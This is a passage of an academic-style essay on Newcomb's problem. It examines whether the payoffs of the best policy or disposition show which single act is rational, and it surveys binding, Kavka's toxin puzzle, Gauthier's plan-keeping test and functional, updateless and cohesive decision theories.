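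Parfit also asks *when* a disposition has to be beneficial. In his example, two people on a desert island can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and makes threats, so the other becomes someone who ignores all threats, and this saves his life. Later, the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. He will carry out the threat, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If it is rational to act on any disposition that has made one's life better overall, the threat-ignorer should keep his coconut and die, which Parfit thinks is absurd. Parfit stipulates that any exception for disastrous cases would have made the disposition less valuable to the man beforehand, so one cannot reply that he should have made one.

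One could avoid this result by counting only the benefits a disposition brings at the time of acting. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But this version of the principle would not support one-boxing, because a disposition to take one box brings its benefit when the predictor examines the agent. By the time she chooses, it can only cost her $1,000. An argument for one-boxing from the value of the disposition must therefore count past benefits, which implies that it is also rational to die for a coconut.

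The one-boxer could point out that the man on the island knows his disposition has already had its effect, while the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether her box is full. This difference matters only if the agent should care about what her choice indicates about the box. In that case she has an evidential reason to take one box and doesn't need a principle about dispositions.

### Rules that usually pay

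Economists also distinguish between acts and rules, though mostly to explain what people do. In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann calls people act-rational if they choose the best act in each situation, and rule-rational if they choose, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole or usually, but not necessarily always.

One of Aumann's examples is the ultimatum game. Two strangers who will never interact again have $100 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both of them with nothing. People usually accept an offer of $35 or more but reject $20, even though $20 is better than nothing and they have no reputation to protect. Aumann suggests that they are following a rule against letting others kick them in the stomach, and that pride and anger make them follow it. He thinks that evolution and learning produce rules that work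 in the usual case but can go wrong in a contrived one.

*Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) studies a strategic advantage of rules of thumb that treat different games alike. A player may gain by following such a rule if her opponent may observe that she does. This resembles Newcomb's problem because the gain depends on how someone else responds to the rule.

One-boxing might well be rule-rational in Aumann's sense. But when Aumann explains why people turn down $20, he lists taking the money as the rational act and rejecting it as what the rule produces. He doesn't argue that people are better off turning it down. His distinction gives us one standard for acts and another for rules, and one-boxers would still have to argue that an agent in a one-shot choice should use the standard for rules.

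They would also have to say which kind of situation the agent is in. Her choice is one that a reliable predictor has forecast, and the best rule for such choices is to take one box. It is also one in which she can take an extra $1,000 without affecting anything else she cares about, and the best rule for choices of that kind is to take the money. Evolution and habit may determine how people in fact group situations, but they don't determine which grouping an agent should use when she has time to think.

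### Arguments for the bridge principle

Perhaps the most common argument for the principle is that a theory of rationality should guide people to success. In *Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, a one-boxer insists that rationality is about winning and that irrational agents shouldn't systematically outperform rational ones. The sceptic agrees that rationality is about winning, that one-boxers are the kind of agent that wins, and that it would be rational to become one before the prediction. But he says that a two-boxer is assessing decisions, and that it seems natural to credit a decision only with the winnings it causes.

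The demand for success is reasonable if it means that a rational agent should do as well as she can in her situation. If it means that being rational must always benefit the agent, no theory can meet it, because somebody could always reward people for being irrational. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards anyone who believes that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. Holding this belief would be beneficial, but the belief would still be false. Likewise, if people who think one-boxing is rational do better, that is a reason to want to think so, but it isn't evidence that one-boxing is rational.

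A one-boxer can answer that Newcomb's predictor differs from the demon because it responds to what people will do, not to what they believe about rationality. Defenders of FDT emphasize this difference, and it does seem to make Newcomb's problem a fairer test than the demon's. But a test that is fair to every theory can still be a test of policies rather than acts, and two-boxers never claimed that their policy would do best on it.

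Another argument questions whether the agent can settle her act separately from her policy. One commenter on the dialogue says that two-boxers treat decisions as if they could fall out of the sky uncaused. In Sjölander's model, the agent's theory is a cause of her act, so if we hold her theory fixed when we calculate what she would win by taking both boxes, we ignore what determines her act. If her act depends on her theory, the argument goes, she could only act differently by being a different kind of agent, and the box's contents would then have been different.

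But another commenter asks whether one-boxers don't treat decision *algorithms* as if they had no causes. This seems to be a good reply. When Sjölander's policy-maker calculates the effect of changing people's theory, she also sets aside what made them hold the theories they do, such as their age and education. Evaluating a policy and evaluating an act both involve setting aside the causes of something to find out its effects, without assuming that it really has no causes. And even if the agent had to be a different kind of person to act differently, it wouldn't follow that acting differently would cause her to have been that kind of person yesterday.

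One-boxers sometimes rely on the principle that whatever is rational once is rational every time, as the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue does. They conclude that two-boxing can't be rational even once, because someone who always two-boxes ends up with far less money than someone who always one-boxes.

But in a series of separate rounds, none of her acts affects what the predictor put in the boxes. A two-boxer can therefore say that each act was rational, even though being disposed to perform them cost her a lot of money. To conclude that at least one of the acts was irrational, we would have to assume the "only if" form of the bridge principle, on which acts are irrational when they belong to an inferior policy.

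The principle can also recommend choices that even EDT rejects. Sjölander notes that a policy of choosing at random can earn more than always taking one box or always taking both. Suppose a predictor can tell how likely a person is to take one box, but can't foresee the result of a coin toss. It fills the opaque box if one-boxing is even slightly more likely than two-boxing. The best policy is then to toss a coin weighted very slightly towards one-boxing and follow the result. Someone who does this always finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and averages almost $1,000,500 in total.

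Suppose the agent has tossed her coin and it has come up "take one box". She knows that the predictor has filled the opaque box, since it forecast that she would follow the coin. According to the bridge principle, she should leave $1,000 behind. Under CDT she should take it, and under EDT she should too if she remains sure that the box is full whichever act she chooses. If she would take it, she is not really someone who follows the coin, and a good predictor might have noticed. That is a reason for her to wish she were someone who followed it, but it is hard to see how it gives her a reason to leave the money now.

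None of this refutes the bridge principle for someone who finds it self-evident, and some people think that a rational agent should act as she would have wanted to in advance. But the examples make it hard to support the principle by pointing out how much money the best policy brings, since nobody disputes that.

### Which arguments for one-boxing need the principle

Ranking theories by average winnings shows only which one it would have been best to adopt originally. Weatherson thinks this is the wrong kind of evidence for EDT in particular, because EDT, like CDT, is what he calls a consequentialist theory, on which agents should choose by looking only at the payoffs that are still possible. Someone who accepts EDT therefore can't coherently appeal to the ranking. Weatherson leaves open whether people who reject consequentialism in this sense can.

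His coin game also shows that an evidentialist can't accept the bridge principle. In that game, always saying "Up" earns more on average than following EDT, which means saying "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails. The bridge principle therefore requires "Up" on tails, where EDT requires "Down". So an evidentialist can't consistently use the principle to defend one-boxing.

The objection is therefore serious for anyone who ranks policies, dispositions or theories by their payoffs and then infers directly which single act is rational. It applies to the policy-maker's calculation, to appeals to what evolution favours, and to the claim that rational agents are the ones who win. Ahmed and Price are also open to it when they conclude that it is rational to play the "strategy" that does better on average.

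It is not obvious that the objection touches Ahmed's argument when he states it in terms of acts, since what an agent should expect from each act, given her evidence, is not the value of a policy. In Sjölander's notation, the agent should take one box under EDT when

p(Y = 1 | A = 1) − p(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z.

The threshold is the same as the policy-maker's, but the quantity on the left is now the probability of a two-boxing prediction given two-boxing, minus its probability given one-boxing. D does not appear in it. If the predictor is equally accurate for both acts, the condition reduces to the familiar requirement that its accuracy exceed 50.05%.

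This condition and the policy-maker's give different results when the predictor looks only for a gene. Training people to take one box wouldn't change its predictions, so Δ is zero, and the policy-maker should train everyone to take both. But under EDT, an agent who has no other evidence about whether she carries the gene should take one box, just like the player in Bluecomb who has never seen her own eyes. Ahmed's argument and the argument from the best policy therefore support opposite choices, so a two-boxer can't dismiss Ahmed for confusing a policy with an act. The two-boxer has to explain why an agent should ignore what her choice indicates about whether she has the gene when she knows that the choice can't affect it.

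## Commitments made before the prediction and acts done after it

A causal decision theorist denies that the best policy determines which act is rational, but she still has reason to care which policy she follows. If she hears about the game before the predictor makes its forecast, she may be able to influence the forecast. CDT's advice about giving up the $1,000 therefore depends on whether she gets the chance to do so before or after the forecast.

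### What binding is worth

Suppose that on the day before the forecast, somebody offers to sell the agent a device that binds her to taking one box, so that she cannot reconsider later. The predictor will notice the device and will remain 90% accurate. The agent knows that without the device she will follow CDT and take both boxes. If the device costs c, the causal values are

U(buy) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 − c = $900,000 − c

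U(don't buy) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

According to CDT, she should therefore buy the device at any price below $799,000. The two averages are causal values here, because buying the device makes the predictor more likely to fill the box. EDT uses the same averages to rank the acts themselves. An evidentialist would pay nothing for the device, since she expects to take one box anyway.

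If the seller arrives after the prediction, the device can no longer affect what is in the box. It would only make the agent $1,000 poorer, so she should refuse it even if it is free.

She may not know whether the predictor has made its forecast yet. Let q be her probability that it has. Her expected gain from a free device is

(1 − q) × $799,000 − q × $1,000 = $799,000 − $800,000 × q,

which is positive as long as q is below 0.99875. Even if she is 99% sure that she is too late, she expects to gain $7,000 by binding herself.

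She applies the same test before and after the forecast, by asking what her act will cause. Binding herself before the forecast can cause the box to be full, and the $1,000 she will later leave behind is part of the cost. Once the forecast has been made, leaving the $1,000 causes nothing she wants. She can therefore consistently pay so much to stop herself from making a choice she considers rational, though this may seem embarrassing for CDT.

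### A contract with a penalty

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) analyzes a similar offer for agents who make several choices in a row. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost her another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. In the paper's model, the predictor always predicts one-boxing if she signs, and is 99% accurate if she doesn't.

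| Plan | Causal value | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

A causal agent signs the contract and then takes one box, while an evidential agent takes one box without signing. The causal agent could still take both boxes and pay the penalty, but the penalty is larger than the $1,000 she would gain. Taking one box therefore dominates once she has signed, and CDT recommends it without any appeal to her earlier plan.

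The causal values for not signing assume that she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she knows she will take both boxes, she should expect only $11,000 without the contract, so signing would be worth up to $989,000 to her instead of $499,000.

One might hope that a causal agent who has missed the chance to sign could still find a reason to take one box by evaluating her whole future policy instead of her next act. Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. Write h for what has happened so far, s for a hidden state such as the contents of the box, and e for what she observes next. Let π be her policy for all her remaining choices, and a the act it prescribes now. The expression do(a) means that we set the act from outside and ignore its usual causes. Their result is

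P(e | h, do(π)) = P(e | h, do(a)).

To prove it, they start with the probability of everything she will observe from now on if we set all her remaining acts. For each hidden state, this is a product of P(s | h), P(e | s, h, a) and one further factor for each later observation. To find the probability of e alone, we add up the products over everything she might observe later. The later factors then sum to 1 and disappear, leaving

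Σ_s P(s | h) P(e | s, h, a),

which depends only on her present act. Her later acts come too late to affect e, and because we set them from outside, they provide no evidence about s.

So once the agent is facing the boxes, CDT recommends the same act whether she thinks of herself as choosing an act or a policy. The proof assumes that a policy affects the world only through the acts it prescribes, so it doesn't cover Sjölander's model, in which the agent's theory can influence the prediction directly.

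The distinction matters for EDT. In another of their examples, an agent may have a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. She can pay a doctor to remove it, which has a value of −4, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. If she treats only her next act as evidence, skipping the doctor has a value of about −4.3, so she goes. If she also counts the fact that she would refuse to pet a kitten, she becomes more confident that she is healthy. The value of skipping the doctor then rises to about −3.5, so she stays home.

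### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The agent would not have to pay for a device or a contract if she could simply decide, before the prediction, to take one box. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) gives a reason to doubt that she can.

A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink. The agreement forbids you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

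You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. If you can see that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, you can't intend to drink, however much someone offers you for intending it. In the same way, you can't make yourself believe something just because someone offers you money to believe it.

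Someone who knows that she follows CDT has this problem on the day before the prediction. She has an excellent reason to intend to take one box, but she foresees that she will have a reason to take both. If Kavka is right, she can't get the million just by resolving to take one box, so a binding device would be very valuable to her.

EDT doesn't give you a reason to drink the toxin either, because by the afternoon you can check your bank balance. In Kavka's story, you remember Newcomb's problem and hope to find that earlier recipients got the money only when they drank, but you learn that nobody has received the offer before. The puzzle is therefore closer to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Anyone who thinks you should drink needs a principle that goes beyond both EDT and CDT.

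### Gauthier's test for keeping a plan

David Gauthier defended such a principle for many years. His 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* argues for constrained maximisation. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* summarises this as the view that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) extends the idea to plans in general.

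He imagines two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. Both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen first needs to assure his neighbour that he will return the help, but he is a poor liar, and he is about to retire to Florida, where nobody will know whether he kept his word. If returning the help will be irrational, he can't sincerely say that he will do it, so both farmers harvest alone.

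Gauthier thinks this shows that we have misunderstood what the farmer has reason to do. In his view, we should assess ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses them, counting the opportunities they open up as well as the acts they recommend. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating would select it. He proposes that someone who has made a commitment should carry it out if, when the time comes, she expects to be better off keeping it than if she had never committed herself.

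This test doesn't require her to keep every promise. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, is allowed to break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to him should pay, even if he later realises that the seller would have accepted $50.

Drinking the toxin also passes, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He points out that it would be rational to spend an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the donor. Deciding to drink would earn the same million without the discomfort.

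Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, which means sticking to the best plan, on similar grounds in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argues that a resolute person does better than someone who foresees that she will abandon her plan and pays to prevent it. In the contract example, the resolute person would save $300,000. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from the usual verdict on Kavka's puzzle. Mele criticises both responses in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996).

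We can apply Gauthier's test to an agent who sincerely planned, before the forecast, to take one box.

| What she sees when she chooses | Expected winnings if she keeps the plan | Expected winnings if she had never planned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed opaque box | $900,000 | $101,000 | Take one box |
| A transparent box, full | $1,000,000 | $101,000 | Take one box |
| A transparent box, empty | $0 | $101,000 | Take both |

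In the last row, she makes an exception because the plan has turned out badly. Gauthier noticed that exceptions like this can make a commitment useless. Suppose the first farmer gets 8 from mutual help with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, compared with 5 if they work alone. Beforehand, the assurance has an expected value of 6.4, so it is worth giving. But if he is unlucky, under the test he should break his word. His neighbour can foresee this and would rather work alone than take the risk.

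Gauthier assesses the assurance as part of a policy. If a policy of giving and honouring such assurances leaves the farmer better off overall, he should keep his word even when he has been unlucky. But no policy can rationally require an act so disastrous that it outweighs all the benefits the policy has brought. This weakens Gauthier's earlier view that one should carry out any plan it was rational to adopt. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that the man on the desert island should let himself be blown up over a coconut. Gauthier also concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in time.

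A causal decision theorist will ask why the comparison with never having planned should matter when she chooses. On the afternoon when she decides whether to drink, she can't undo her plan, and she keeps the million either way. The comparison shows that the plan was worth making, which nobody denies. The couch also shows less than Gauthier suggests. Someone strapped to it doesn't choose to drink the toxin, so we can agree that she was wise to lie down without agreeing that a free person has a reason to drink.

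Gauthier answers that acts have no standard of their own comparable to truth for beliefs. On his view, an act is rational only because it results from a way of deliberating that serves the agent's aims. But this is a version of the bridge principle from policies to acts, which two-boxers reject.

### Losses that only binding would prevent

A defender of standard decision theory can respond to these cases by blaming the agent's circumstances. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) develops this response through a series of puzzles about infinitely many decisions.

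In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed period. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Suppose she is sure that taking a piece won't influence her later choices. Each piece then gives her a little more apple and can't make the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. She should therefore take every piece, but then she will have taken infinitely many and must leave the Garden.

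Eve would bind herself to stop after a million pieces if she could. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) generalises their defence into the Binding Principle and argues against it. Under this principle, if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

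Meacham shows that the Binding Principle would strengthen the average-winnings argument. Without it, causal decision theorists can cite games in which evidentialists also end up poorer, such as the baseball bets and Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Under the principle, neither game counts against EDT, because an evidentialist who could bind herself would avoid both losses. Before hearing the announcement, she would commit to backing the Yankees, and before seeing what was in the boxes, she would commit to taking only one.

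The principle doesn't excuse CDT in the same way. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so even if she can bind herself to taking one box, she has no causal reason to do so. She takes both and usually gets $1,000. Her poverty therefore doesn't depend on an inability to bind herself. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists.

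The principle does help CDT in a different case. A man in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo knows that Death has probably predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. Whenever he gets closer to one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wastes hours this way. He would rather reach either city quickly, so he would bind himself to keep walking in one direction if he could.

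Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone the power to bind herself adds new options, which changes her decision problem. A theory's good advice in the new problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in the old one. He finds a weaker claim plausible: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it unless the person could bind herself.

Eve's loss doesn't qualify for this excuse, because some rules would keep her in the Garden. Meacham describes one, committal decision theory, on which an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judged by her initial beliefs and desires. She doesn't need willpower or a prior plan. But the rule has its own odd results, such as requiring an alcoholic to go to a bar she enjoys because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

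Wells objects to the Binding Principle for another reason. He points out that causalists make money in Newcomb Coin Toss even though they can't bind themselves, so an evidentialist who loses money there can't blame her loss on the same inability. Wells accepts a weaker principle like Meacham's, but it doesn't help the evidentialist, since CDT avoids the loss without binding.

The weaker principle doesn't help a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem either, because followers of EDT average $900,000 there without binding themselves. She has to rely on the opportunity reply, which does identify a difference between the two groups.

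### Rationality at a single moment

The defence of Eve assumes that rationality applies to choices one at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if each of a person's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticising the whole series. They compare Eve to a group of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising her on one piece of apple. An adviser who can't influence the others and cares only about Eve should tell her to take the piece, even if the advisers' combined advice is disastrous.

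Brian Hedden defends a general view of this kind in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He holds that what it is rational for someone to do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. An earlier plan may still matter because it reminds her of considerations she has forgotten, or because changing it would have drawbacks. But having made the plan herself does not in itself give her more reason to follow it than if someone else had made it for her.

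This removes the authority that Gauthier and McClennen give to past plans. They can reply that people who treat their plans this way foreseeably do worse. Gauthier's complaint, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall puts it, is that people who always maximise their own utility are likely to do worse, by that standard, than if they accepted a theory that required them to keep beneficial agreements. They miss out on joint harvests and the billionaire's money. A person also differs from a group of advisers because she can form an intention today that shapes what she does tomorrow.

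Defenders of the moment-by-moment view can accept most of this. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if someone can make a plan and cause herself to follow it without further reflection, that ability is well worth using. But using it is a way of binding herself. The two sides disagree only about a person who reconsiders and sees that keeping the plan will bring her nothing more. People like her do worse over a lifetime, which was a reason for her to become less inclined to reconsider, but it is harder to see how it gives her a reason to drink the toxin now.

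Hedden's view doesn't favour CDT over EDT. An evidentialist facing a closed box takes only that box because of what she believes at that moment, whether or not she ever planned to. Hedden and Caspar Hare devised the three-crates case as an argument against CDT.

An appeal to past plans also does not cover everyone who faces Newcomb's problem. If an agent first hears of the game after the prediction, she has no plan to keep, and under Gauthier's test she should do whatever she expects to be best from that point on. If the prediction was made before she was born, she could never have made a plan that influenced it. Anyone defending one-boxing in these cases would have to appeal to her choice as evidence of what is in the box, or to a policy she would have wanted but never had the chance to adopt.

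## Theories that choose the policy with the best average

Some decision theorists think an agent should follow the policy she would have wanted in advance, even if she never had the chance to adopt it. They build the bridge principle from policies to acts into their theories. An agent who follows one of these theories takes one box without binding herself or making a plan beforehand. In some other cases, she carries out the best policy after learning that she will lose money, or even her life, and gain nothing by doing so.

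### Testing decision theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives a general justification for this approach. False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can stop people from getting what they want, but Greene finds it odd to think that rationality could too. Among people with the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, we might expect the most rational to do best.

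Decision theorists usually defend a theory by deriving it from axioms or by checking its verdicts against intuition. Greene instead appeals to naturalism, the view that philosophy should work much like science, and proposes judging decision theories by experiment, as a pharmacologist judges drugs. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued for something similar in game theory. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win if they match. Either match is equally good, so the standard advice is to pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice most people say "heads" and win more often. Schelling thought the best available rule was rational because it worked, whatever the rationale for it.

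Greene's experiments are thought experiments. We first describe all the agent's beliefs that matter to her choice. We then imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that if she is 90% confident in a predictor, it is right 90% of the time. Finally, we vary one thing, hold fixed whatever it does not cause, and work out the average results.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more if we vary only the act. If we vary the decision theory that people follow, the predictor's forecasts change too, and people who follow a one-boxing theory earn far more. Greene concludes that the dispute over the problem is about which of these to vary. In some other cases, it doesn't matter which we vary. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it can cause the lesion, so both comparisons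 favour smoking for someone who enjoys it. On a simple application of EDT, however, she should abstain.

Varying the theory gives the same calculation that Sjölander's policy-maker performs, but Greene takes it to settle what a single agent should do. Naturalism can't support that step by itself, because a scientist could run either experiment. The medical comparison may even favour the two-boxer. A patient deciding whether to swallow a pill wants to know what the pill will do to her, and learning that somebody gives money to people disposed to refuse pills wouldn't help her.

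Greene's argument also does not apply if the prediction was made before the agent was born, since no theory the agent adopts could influence it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would study whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality.

### Choosing the output of a function

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguishes problems in which the payoff depends only on what an agent does from problems in which it depends on the type of decision she makes, which other people may be able to foresee. Newcomb's problem is of the second kind. Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria who makes the type of decision with the highest expected payoff. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, and she doesn't need to believe that her choice affects what is in it. A causal decision theorist who expected to face such problems, and who could change how she makes decisions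 before the predictions were made, would turn herself into someone like Gloria.

In timeless decision theory, an agent's decision is the output of an abstract computation, which a predictor's model of her may also carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, develop this idea into FDT. An agent who follows FDT reasons in four steps:

1. She treats her way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act.
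2. She works out what else depends on that function, such as a forecast by someone who has modelled her.
3. For each act, she supposes that the function returns it, adjusts everything that depends on the function, and leaves the rest alone.
4. She performs the act that has the highest expected utility on this supposition.

In the running example, the opaque box is 90% likely to be full if the FDT agent's function returns "one box" and 10% likely if it returns "both boxes". Her expected values therefore match EDT's, but her reasoning differs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both answers depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent ignores mere correlations, such as both calculators happening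 to be pink.

Write x for what the agent has observed, F for her decision function and E for expected value. CDT and FDT then recommend the act a that maximises

CDT: E(u | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(u | do(F(x) = a)).

Under CDT, the agent first updates her beliefs on x and then supposes an act. Under FDT, she uses x only to pick which output to suppose, the one her function returns for someone who has seen x, so she still counts situations in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent who sees two full boxes therefore leaves the thousand, because in the hypothetical in which she takes both boxes, she probably never sees both full.

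Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend FDT against both of its rivals. One of the cases they use shows how it differs from EDT. An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether this is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and he expects her to pay, or if there are termites and he expects her to refuse. Otherwise he sends nothing. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that her house is sound, so she should pay under EDT. But if termites have probability t, people who would pay lose an average of

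t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000,

while people who would refuse lose only t × $1,000,000. Under FDT and CDT she should refuse, because the termites don't depend on her decision function or on her act.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

If an agent's function returns "one box", it is mathematically impossible for the function to return "both boxes" for the same input. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this worried him when he reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, because in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction. From the supposition that she takes both, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, but equally that it would hold a million dollars.

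Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a good theory of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that the agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change if her function returned something else. Levinstein and Soares also leave this problem to future work, along with the question of when two algorithms are similar enough to count.

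William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or computing the same answers in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks this depends on how we interpret the display. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's function, and hence what she should do, depends on an arbitrary interpretation.

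A predictor can also succeed without modelling anyone. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its predictions only on where people are from. MacAskill says that, on the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes, although the case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on the predictor's method. Predictors can vary by small steps from this one to a perfect simulation, so at some point a tiny change in the predictor must reverse FDT's recommendation.

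A defender can accept the verdict about the Scots, as the researcher Abram Demski has suggested. Becoming disposed to take one box doesn't make anyone Scottish, so the best policy against this predictor is to take both, just as it is when the predictor looks only for a gene. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to follow the best policy. But the defender can no longer argue for one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers are richer, since they are also richer in this case, where the best policy is to take both boxes.

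### Policies chosen by earlier beliefs

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies more directly to whole policies. The agent ranks every rule for turning observations into acts by its expected utility, using the probabilities she had before she observed anything. She then does whatever the best rule prescribes for what she has seen. The 2017 paper's version of FDT evaluates one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks policies, but they say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

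Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham formulated in 2010, is a close relative of his committal theory. The agent chooses a comprehensive strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and ranks strategies by

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) u(w).

Here w is a possible world, and ic stands for her initial credences, the credences she would have if she had no evidence. The colon means "supposing that she follows S". Meacham leaves open whether to read that supposition causally or evidentially, so his theory doesn't need decision functions or impossible suppositions.

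Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, the best strategy includes giving up harmless smoking. On the causal reading, a strategy of one-boxing is worthwhile only if adopting it might still influence the forecast. By the earlier calculation about binding devices, an agent facing a 90% accurate predictor must think there is more than a 0.125% chance that the forecast has not yet been made. But someone with no evidence has no idea what the date is, and Greene doubts that she has any definite probability that the forecast is still to come. FDT may avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on where in time the agent is.

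| Theory | What the agent ranks | Whose beliefs she uses | What varies with her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (2017 version) | Outputs of her function, given what she has seen | Her own, without ruling out what she might have seen instead | Whatever depends on the function |
| Updateless | Policies for every observation | Her own, before any observation | Whatever depends on the policy |
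| Cohesive | Strategies for every decision problem | Her own, before any evidence at all | Left open: effects, or whatever the strategy indicates |

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes another variant, which keeps CDT's causal notion of dependence but applies it to policies. Barnett designed it with AI systems in mind, since others may be able to copy them or read their code. An agent who follows it ignores some of what she observes, which Barnett considers a virtue when the agent needs to give others assurances they can rely on.

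### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging shows what it means to ignore an observation. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin for an agent, and will never do so again. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him on tails. She first hears about the arrangement when he tells her that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

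| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| People who would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figures in the table are for a predictor who is never wrong. If he is right 90% of the time, people who would pay get $4,450 on average, and people who would refuse get $500. Paying is the better policy as long as his accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

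Under the updateless theory the agent should pay, and the formula for FDT gives the same answer, because both keep the heads outcome in the sum. Under CDT and EDT she should refuse, because she knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can neither cause nor indicate anything good. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a one-boxer does not yet know whether her box is full.

A defender could compare the payment to an insurance premium due at the end of the year. Someone whose house hasn't burned down gets nothing for the money, but that doesn't make the policy a bad one. The comparison explains why the arrangement was attractive beforehand. However, a policyholder usually has a contract to honour, whereas the agent never agreed to anything and the predictor can't make her pay.

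Under Gauthier's test for keeping a plan, she could also refuse to pay, since paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never adopted the policy. Gauthier makes an exception for assurances that belong to a beneficial policy. Someone could extend that exception to her case, but she would then have to justify paying by gains that go only to people whose coin landed heads.

### The bomb in the left box

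MacAskill's best-known objection is a case with much higher stakes. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but it holds a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right box. The predictor makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone else.

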